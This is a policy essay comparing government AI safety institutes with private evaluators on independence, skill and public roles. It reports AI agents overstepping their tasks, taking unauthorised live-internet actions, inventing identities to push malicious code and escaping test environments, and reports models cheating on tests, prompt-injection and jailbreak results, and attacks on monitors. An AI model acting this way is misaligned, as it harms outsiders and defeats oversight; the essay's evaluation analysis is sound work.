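A team that shares an office with the people it assesses will learn more about them, but may also come to like or depend on them. METR is often criticised for its social ties, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

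METR's record gives some reason for confidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without ending the relationship. In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR considered weak evidence. Five months later Anthropic gave METR six desks. However, METR had criticised the quality of an argument and had not tried to stop a profitable release.

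Accenture's case raises sharper questions about money, because Anthropic pays Accenture for its work as an evaluator and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible future sale is an interest readers should know about.

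Better access can be worth some loss of independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator with only public access finds 30% of a model's serious problems and reports them all. An embedded team finds 70% but, out of friendship or fear of losing access, reports only 80% of those. The public then hears about 56% of the problems from the embedded team, compared with 30% from the outside evaluator. The embedded team would have to withhold more than half of its findings before the outside evaluator became more useful.

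But this arithmetic leaves out the greater trust readers will place in a clean report from a team with badges and laptops. If that team suppresses a finding, readers will be more misled. A right to object publicly to redactions therefore matters nearly as much as the access. METR has that right at Anthropic, and Apollo can explain how redactions at OpenAI affect its conclusions. It also helps if other evaluators, who have no inside access to lose, keep testing the released models.

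Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Bank examiners also work for the state, and a bank can't remove them.

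Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named AISI or CAISI among its embedded evaluators. Civil servants embedded at a developer would not depend on it for their salaries, and they could rotate between companies before growing too close to the staff. But developers might reasonably hesitate to show trade secrets to a government that could later restrict their exports, as the US government did in June. Unless a law gave the civil servants a right of entry, as some current bills propose in different forms, a company could also revoke their access as easily as METR's.

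## Competence: what public evaluators have found, compared with the others

Testers need skill to make good use of access. On the gap-filling view, companies and private evaluators can do most tests at least as well as a public body, and part of that claim can be checked against their published results. Most of the public evidence comes from AISI, because CAISI's recent reports cover Chinese models.

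### AISI's hacking tests

AISI measures hacking ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task requires one kind of skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rates their difficulty by how much security experience a person would need, from very little to ten years or more. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own.

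For two years the public saw little of this work. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the time it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By April 2026 AISI estimated that the doubling time for models' abilities had fallen from eight months to four, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. One of AISI's measures is the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, which would nearly triple in a year at the slower rate and grow eightfold at the faster one.

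Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the ranges in April. The range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a newer version of the same model in six of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved, so it was probably better, and an institute that had tested only the older version would have missed the improvement.

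AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no planted weakness. AISI spent five months building it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. Models started without login details and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems.

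In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and there was no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that should have taken them several steps to reach. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity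 simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". The models did not have internet access, however.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success can't be explained entirely by an easy network. Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result didn't show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

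The result also reflects both well and badly on AISI's competence. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its review missed the router mistake. But few organisations could have built a test this demanding, and AISI published enough about the test's faults for readers to discount the result.

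### Attacks on safeguards

OpenAI's safeguards were off in Zero Energy, so it did not test them. AISI worked with a private company, Gray Swan, on one of its largest tests of safeguards. In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest, hosted by AISI, to make AI agents break their own rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack.

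About 3.4% of the attempts worked, but an attacker can keep trying and copy what worked for others. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that when researchers reused attacks from the contest, a single try succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten tries. Instructions hidden in websites, PDFs or emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Attacks also carried over between models. One prompt succeeded 58% of the time against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% against the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

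In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a trick that works on many different harmful requests. Automation lets a small team test many more attacks than it could write by hand. AISI's researchers have also attacked the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. Companies can do this work too, but they have less reason to publish a successful attack on their own products.

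### One model, three kinds of tester

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI, AISI and the private testing company Irregular all tested it. OpenAI measured its hacking ability and its resistance to people seeking help with an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of hacking tests, including a search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. AISI tested it on Zero Energy and, in other simulations, checked whether it attacked targets without being told to. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's scores on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark.

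| Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does the model refuse when people use tricks to get help with hacking? | It refused 91.5% of requests; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| OpenAI | How well does it do on ExploitBench? | 100% on the public version; 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months |
| Irregular | Can it find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems? | 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium, 39% of hard and none of the "elite" ones |
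| Irregular | Can it plan and complete a whole attack? | 59% on average; GPT-5.6 Sol managed 27% |
| AISI | Can it take over a hardened network with its hacking safeguards off? | Yes, in all 11 completed runs |
| AISI | Does it attack without permission? | In simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models |

All three found that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, so the company was not playing down its model's abilities.

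OpenAI and AISI disagreed about how Astra behaves. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's praise for the model as good at "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently". In AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to launch a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. Both descriptions could be true if Astra is careful in everyday work and reckless when a task is very hard, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's description would not have known about the second possibility. AISI knew what to look for because it had seen a different model attempt the same kind of attack two months earlier.

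Hacking ability seems to be growing faster on some testers' evaluations than on others. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on Irregular's hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, while success on Zero Energy, a long attack, went from no runs to every completed run. Success on a long attack can rise much more sharply than success on each step, because one failure can end the attack. A model with an 80% chance of completing each step of a 20-step attack will finish the whole attack about 1% of the time. With a 98% chance at each step, it will finish about 67% of the time. Both kinds of test are valid, but a reader who sees only the long one may think the ability appeared suddenly.

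Irregular's difficulty ratings also call for some caution, because how hard a challenge is for people seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

These three opinions are only partly independent, because the testers' work overlaps. AISI and Irregular have published joint research showing that evaluators need to let models work for longer to see what they can do. AISI also built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and many evaluators run their tests on AISI's Inspect software. AISI and the private specialists therefore learn from each other, which probably makes all of them better but their errors less independent.

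### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it and users can remove its safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how soon anyone will have access to the hacking ability of today's best closed models. Public and private evaluators have both measured this the way CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag, by finding the closed model that the open one matches and checking how much earlier that model came out.

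AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October. CAISI's assessment, which NIST published, matched AISI's lower figure.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
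| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of hacking ability | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. On the narrow tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts, and only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. Both Chinese models fell further behind on The Last Ones, which required them to carry a plan through many steps. AISI gives this test less weight because it provides less evidence. DeepSeek's model did worse on it than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the best of its time, and AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months leaves this result out.

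The measured gap also depends on timing, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and a new one scores 80 in April. An open model that scores 80 in October is six months behind. If it scores 79, the latest closed model it can match is February's, so it is eight months behind. AISI compared the open models it tested with closed ones released before the big jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and warned that the result did not predict how quickly open models would catch up with those two. Epoch tested a later open model and reported a higher figure, which could mean that the April jumps widened the gap, or only that Epoch's tests were different.

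AISI gave every model the same limit on the amount of text it could process, but the models' costs differed widely. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek's failures were partly bad luck, but not if there were a step it could never get past. AISI also made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

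Epoch's answer is about as useful as AISI's, even though Epoch has no government powers or secret information. Anyone can download the open models, and testers can buy access to most of the closed ones. Besides measuring the gap, Epoch reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

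AISI's figure reached official advice more directly. In December Haigh, citing AISI's work, told British organisations to expect open models with Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC has worked with AISI for years and helped to review its tests, though a private estimate could have supported the same warning.

### Ranking companies by name

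At the start of December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which ranks the leading companies' models by name on 17 measures of safety and behaviour. Neither AISI nor CAISI does this regularly. One measure is how often an AI agent cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

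Google did much better at resisting hidden instructions, a difference that a single safety score for each company would not have shown. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at this. Hidden instructions took them over only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan says that it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also sells testing to AI developers, and it released 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia at about the same time. Nvidia's poor results suggest that the partnership did not lead Gray Swan to rank Nvidia leniently, though it could still have subtly affected what Gray Swan chose to measure.

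Another private ranking gives very different figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, on which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, so any OpenAI model on the list must have cheated at least that often. In Gray Swan's ranking, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, though both lists put Grok and at least one Gemini model near the bottom. The two lists may cover different model versions, and cheating also depends on the instructions. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, said that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. One such figure is therefore a weak basis for choosing a supplier.

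Public bodies do name models when they publish. In July AISI reported how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had cheated in its hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. But AISI published the comparison mainly to explain a problem with its own evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has only found a way round it. The comparison covered only two companies, both of which cooperate closely with AISI, and left out the companies a customer might have most reason to worry about.

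Evaluators may be this cautious partly because companies give them access voluntarily. METR has admitted avoiding comparisons between companies to protect its relations with them, and AISI depends on the same companies for early access. Gray Swan has less to lose by ranking models that anyone can use. A private evaluator is making comparisons that the public ones have not made, which is the opposite of what the gap-filling view would predict.

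### The August 2026 incident

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated hacking challenges. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

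Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or about one in five. The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so this doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in a fifth of all hard tasks.

AISI's choices helped to cause the incident. It had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters, as evaluators commonly do in such tests. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also went beyond what was permitted when the instructions were correct. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.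 It had some warning of how resourceful agents had become, because in April it had published a study in which an agent inside a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it.

The security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the team found out through general monitoring rather than monitoring designed for the test. In a statement about this and similar incidents, the NCSC said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

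AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and promised to restrict agents' internet access, monitor tests as they ran so it could block actions in time, and redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its work. It also said it intended to ask METR for an independent review. METR is a natural choice, but AISI is one of its donors, so a reviewer without that tie would be more convincing.

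AI companies had similar accidents and disclosed them in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside evaluation company had connected it to the internet by mistake. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August while Anthropic was preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and says it found nothing else as serious.

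OpenAI's agents affected many more outsiders. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the company notified over 100 organisations, while Meta and Google each disclosed one escape from a test environment. One OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June. By early October, OpenAI had apologised to Australia for both the intrusion and the delay in reporting it, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

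Private evaluators were also involved. TechRadar notes that Irregular was testing the agents in several of the companies' incidents. Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside evaluators for several weeks and restarted them on 31 August. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company now requires evaluators who use models with reduced safeguards to isolate those models from the internet by default, check the system before a test and monitor the model throughout.

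AISI disclosed its failure quickly and gave more useful detail than most companies did, including the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes. But AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, whereas Anthropic's incidents began with an accidental connection. Despite its government funding and large specialist staff, AISI had a lapse of judgement that private testers could also have had.

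### What the findings changed

No developer appears to have cancelled or delayed a release because of something AISI or CAISI found. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April on its own judgement that the model was too dangerous, Cybersecurity Dive reports. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the warning had come from Amazon researchers. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and the public learned the test result on 1 December.

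OpenAI could reasonably answer that it released Astra with the safeguards that AISI had switched off, and that it had already classed the model as critical. AISI's job is to inform decisions rather than make them. But in October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only appeal to companies not to release systems whose risks they can't control, as Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports.

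The findings have had more effect on other people's defences. Developers have repaired safeguards that AISI broke. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, cited AISI's tests in an open letter urging British business leaders to discuss cyber risks at board level. An AISI result also led directly to the NCSC's advice in December to fix exposed flaws within hours rather than days.

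Much of AISI's work is not public. After the 2025 safeguards contest, Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations that AISI had published, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has published much more since then, but selectively. It measured the open-weight gap at 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, but published that figure only in July 2026, when it had a newer one for comparison. Its 2026 posts about named frontier models mostly concern hacking and misbehaviour. Its posts on biology that year covered methods and specialised tools, and did not rank the leading chatbots by how much they could help someone make a weapon.

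Security concerns can justify some of this secrecy, especially in biology. But outsiders can judge AISI's competence only from the tests it chose to publish, and AISI is much less likely to publish a test that was badly designed or that missed a danger which appeared later.

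## Work that only a government body can do

AISI may be the only body that can do some of the work it keeps secret. The five main candidates for such work are testing models against secret knowledge of weapons and attacks, testing models whose makers hire no auditor, warning ministries and infrastructure operators before a release, paying for shared tools and measurement science, and bringing rival companies together to agree on technical practice.

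A government could instead give a private evaluator public money and security clearances to do these jobs. In most cases the evaluator could then do the technical work, and the government would keep only a related power or decision.

| Job | What a cleared private evaluator could do | What would stay with the government |
|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | Write, run and score the tests | Choosing who sees the secrets and what to make public |
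| Models without an auditor | Nearly everything, if anyone can download the model | Perhaps the bill |
| Early warnings | Find the danger and explain it | Ordering departments to act on it |
| Tools and measurement | Build and maintain them | Much of the bill |
| Agreement between rivals | Host the meetings and draft the text | Protection from competition law |

### Secret knowledge of weapons and attacks

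The 2025 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*, found biological and chemical risks hard to assess because much of the relevant research is classified. For example, a government might know from a failed plot that most amateurs cannot complete one step in making a nerve agent. A chemist without that knowledge might not think to ask a chatbot about the step, and publishing the question would show criminals what to work on. An evaluator with a security clearance can put the question to a copy of the model on government computers, so the developer never sees it.

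AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build such information into their tests. Some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. CAISI draws on a task force of national security experts from across the US government. Microsoft, which tests its own models, told CNN that CAISI adds national security expertise (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

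These ties have drawbacks. AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted that partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. An evaluator that gets classified information from a ministry eager to buy AI may also find it awkward to tell that ministry that a model is unreliable.

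Developers also struggle to act on secret tests, since a company can't easily fix a fault it isn't allowed to see. Anthropic described one solution in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, gave the company a list of signs that a nuclear question is dangerous, written so that staff without security clearances could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for conversations with Claude. Only government officials, not a private evaluator, could decide what the list was allowed to include.

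### The contractors who design nuclear weapons

Private employees can handle classified information. Contractors run 16 of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including all three that design and maintain nuclear weapons. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The government owns Los Alamos, but a company formed by the University of California, Texas A&M University and the non-profit Battelle runs it. The scientists work for the contractors, hold government clearances and are not bound by civil service pay scales. Since people employed on these terms already design nuclear weapons, they can also test what a chatbot knows about them.

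The laboratories also show that a contractor can keep some independence from politicians. Each year their directors must assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable. By law, the cabinet secretaries who receive these assessments must send them to the president unchanged, though they may add comments. CAISI is part of the government, but no such rule protects its findings.

A contractor still depends on the state for funding, classified information and security clearances, so a private evaluator that took on this work would lose some of its freedom to displease officials. Governments can also take the work back. Britain handed the running of its Atomic Weapons Establishment to contractors in 1993 and resumed direct control in 2021.

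This weakens a claim by Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman whose bill would make government review of powerful models compulsory. In November 2026 he said that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The government grants clearances, so the testers' lack of them is a reason to grant some. On capacity, METR's donors promised it about seven times as much money in six months as CAISI gets in a year. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that CAISI lacks the companies' staff and computing power. Gottheimer's claim is stronger for the National Security Agency, which would do the reviews under his bill and is far larger than any private evaluator.

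Others think governments can't keep up. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to know the details of the technology, according to CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. That is surely true, but legislators don't run the tests. Brundage and colleagues argue, more relevantly, that most governments can't hire and keep enough specialists. AISI is an exception at least on speed, having published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

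### Pay, hiring and people who leave

AISI uses allowances to pay staff more than civil service pay limits would otherwise permit. In an older advertisement that The Stack examined, the institute offered a head of safeguards analysis a base salary of £54,710, set by the government's pay bands, plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, which made up roughly half of the total or more. According to an advertisement copied by Jobs Radar, most offers for a research job are between £65,000 and £145,000. The government adds a pension contribution of almost 29%, but only on the base salary.

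These salaries are good for a British official but low for a frontier AI researcher. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in the United States at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares. Most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, which adds to the difficulty CAISI already faces because of its small budget. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, wants industry to pay for most of a proposed American testing body, partly so that the body has enough money to attract world-class specialists.

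Some people do accept the lower pay. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on safeguards, chose London over San Francisco after Harvard. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in a 2024 essay published by AISI that the job offered more influence than working on a technical safety team at an AI company, and that all but one of the people Irving had consulted agreed. But influence is easily lost, which makes it an unreliable way to recruit. A researcher who joined to test the newest models might have reconsidered in September 2026, when Anthropic's latest model was out of reach, and would probably also find a job limited to leftover work less attractive.

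There is little evidence on staff turnover, and most of it concerns leaders. It doesn't show how many ordinary testers leave each year, or whether the best ones leave first. CAISI's directors have left within months of starting. At AISI, Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, has since left to found an AI company in San Francisco, according to CEPA, a think tank.

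### Models whose makers hire no auditor

A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights has little reason to pay a Western auditor. In a statement recorded by the UK Parliament, British ministers have therefore promised that AISI will test both open and closed models from any country. But METR and Epoch AI have tested open-weight Chinese models without the developers' help, so this work depends more on having a sponsor than on being done by a government body.

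The case for public money is stronger for obscure models that few private funders would think of. In October 2026 AISI studied whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data keeps open-weight protein models from learning harmful skills. It found that this worked well without making the models less useful for other purposes, but that further training might undo it. Companies that sell chatbots to millions of people have reputations to protect, but a university group that gives away a protein model may have neither the money for an audit nor a customer asking for one.

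No Western evaluator, private or public, can test a Chinese company's unreleased models unless the company agrees. An intelligence agency might learn something about them by spying, but its findings would rarely reach the public.

### Warnings before a release

The first warning about a dangerous model usually has to come from its developer. Gold reports that Anthropic briefed senior American officials on Mythos in April and let a group of approved organisations use it. A public evaluator can then check whether the company is exaggerating. A private evaluator could too, but non-disclosure agreements are common in this work, so it would often need the developer's permission to share what it learned.

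Only a government can order its own departments to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems, which officials then repaired. A central monitoring service has also helped to cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster repair matters as much as early warning, because a department given 30 days' notice of a new model can fix a flaw before release if the work takes eight days, but not if it takes 50.

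Little is public about warnings that AISI or CAISI gave before particular releases, as one would expect if the warnings were useful. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what may be the two institutes' most valuable work.

### Inspect and the science of measurement

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for testing AI models that it released in May 2024. An Inspect test has three parts: a set of tasks, a description of how the model may work on them, and a rule for scoring the results. In a hacking test, the software might set up a sealed-off computer, give the model a command line, and let it work until it finds a hidden file or runs out of attempts. Inspect records every step, so a tester can check whether the model solved the task or cheated. The tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting.

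AISI says that over 240 people have contributed to Inspect, its testing software, and that a companion project offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutes also use it.

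Economists would call Inspect a public good, because it is free to use and one evaluator's use doesn't limit anyone else's. If ten evaluators would each have spent six months of an engineer's time building similar software, sharing it saves about four and a half years of work. But each of the ten would prefer that another did the work, which is the usual argument for funding it with taxes. A neutral owner also helps when the users are rivals, since OpenAI might hesitate to rely on test software that Anthropic controlled.

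The argument gives a reason for a government to fund the code, but not for officials to write it. EleutherAI, a non-profit, had published a popular free tool for testing language models before AISI existed. Sharing a tool also makes evaluators more likely to make the same mistakes, since a scoring fault in Inspect could mislead METR, Apollo and AISI at once.

Shared advice can fail in the same way. In June 2026 AISI published an *Engineering Playbook* explaining how it runs its tests, including how strictly to isolate a model given the risk of the work. The next month AISI gave its own agents the open internet access that led to its incident. A reader of the playbook could have made the same decision.

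Measurement science has similar economics. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on sequestered data, meaning questions it keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Private groups can also keep questions hidden, but somebody has to pay them. Epoch AI built a hard mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with OpenAI's money and gave OpenAI access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, a month after launching the benchmark. It had held some problems back, so the scores weren't necessarily wrong, but readers would have had no reason to doubt them on this account if a publicly funded body had kept the questions.

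### Getting rivals to agree

AI companies can write down good testing practice without a government. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, gives guidance on how to test for dangerous abilities. But outsiders may see self-interest in anything the largest companies agree on. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to plan a standards body in September 2026, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

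The companies need the government more when they discuss how fast to build AI, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Amodei has said that the US government would have to grant a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to meet regularly on standards and best practice. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord might serve as the waiver, though no court has tested this. METR could host the same meetings, but it couldn't offer the companies this possible legal protection.

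AISI announced its own plan on 12 October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during a model's development. A test just before release comes too late for those dangers. AISI therefore wants to work with developers and others on the practices it considers most urgent, which could later feed into formal technical standards. It does not want to make them compulsory.

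Four days later NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instructions. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, and should resume a test only when their leaders are satisfied with the precautions. AISI would have benefited from following both rules in July. The document draws partly on CAISI's experience of running secure tests, and an agency without that experience would have found it much harder to write.

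### A second job for AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a larger change in November 2026. Since AISI can no longer take early access to American models for granted, they want it to help Britain's private assurance firms, which check AI systems for paying customers. AISI would develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms. It would also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want a British supplier. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing laboratories and certifiers, could then certify firms that met these requirements.

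These firms could use the help. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists 524 companies in a market worth about £1 billion a year, but describes the quality of their work as unclear. Firms struggled to find staff with the right mix of skills, and clients often wouldn't share enough information with them. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an accredited organisation. The roadmap also gives a reason to doubt the timing of the November proposal. Officials considered accrediting firms but decided that the market wasn't mature enough, so they chose to begin with professional standards for individuals.

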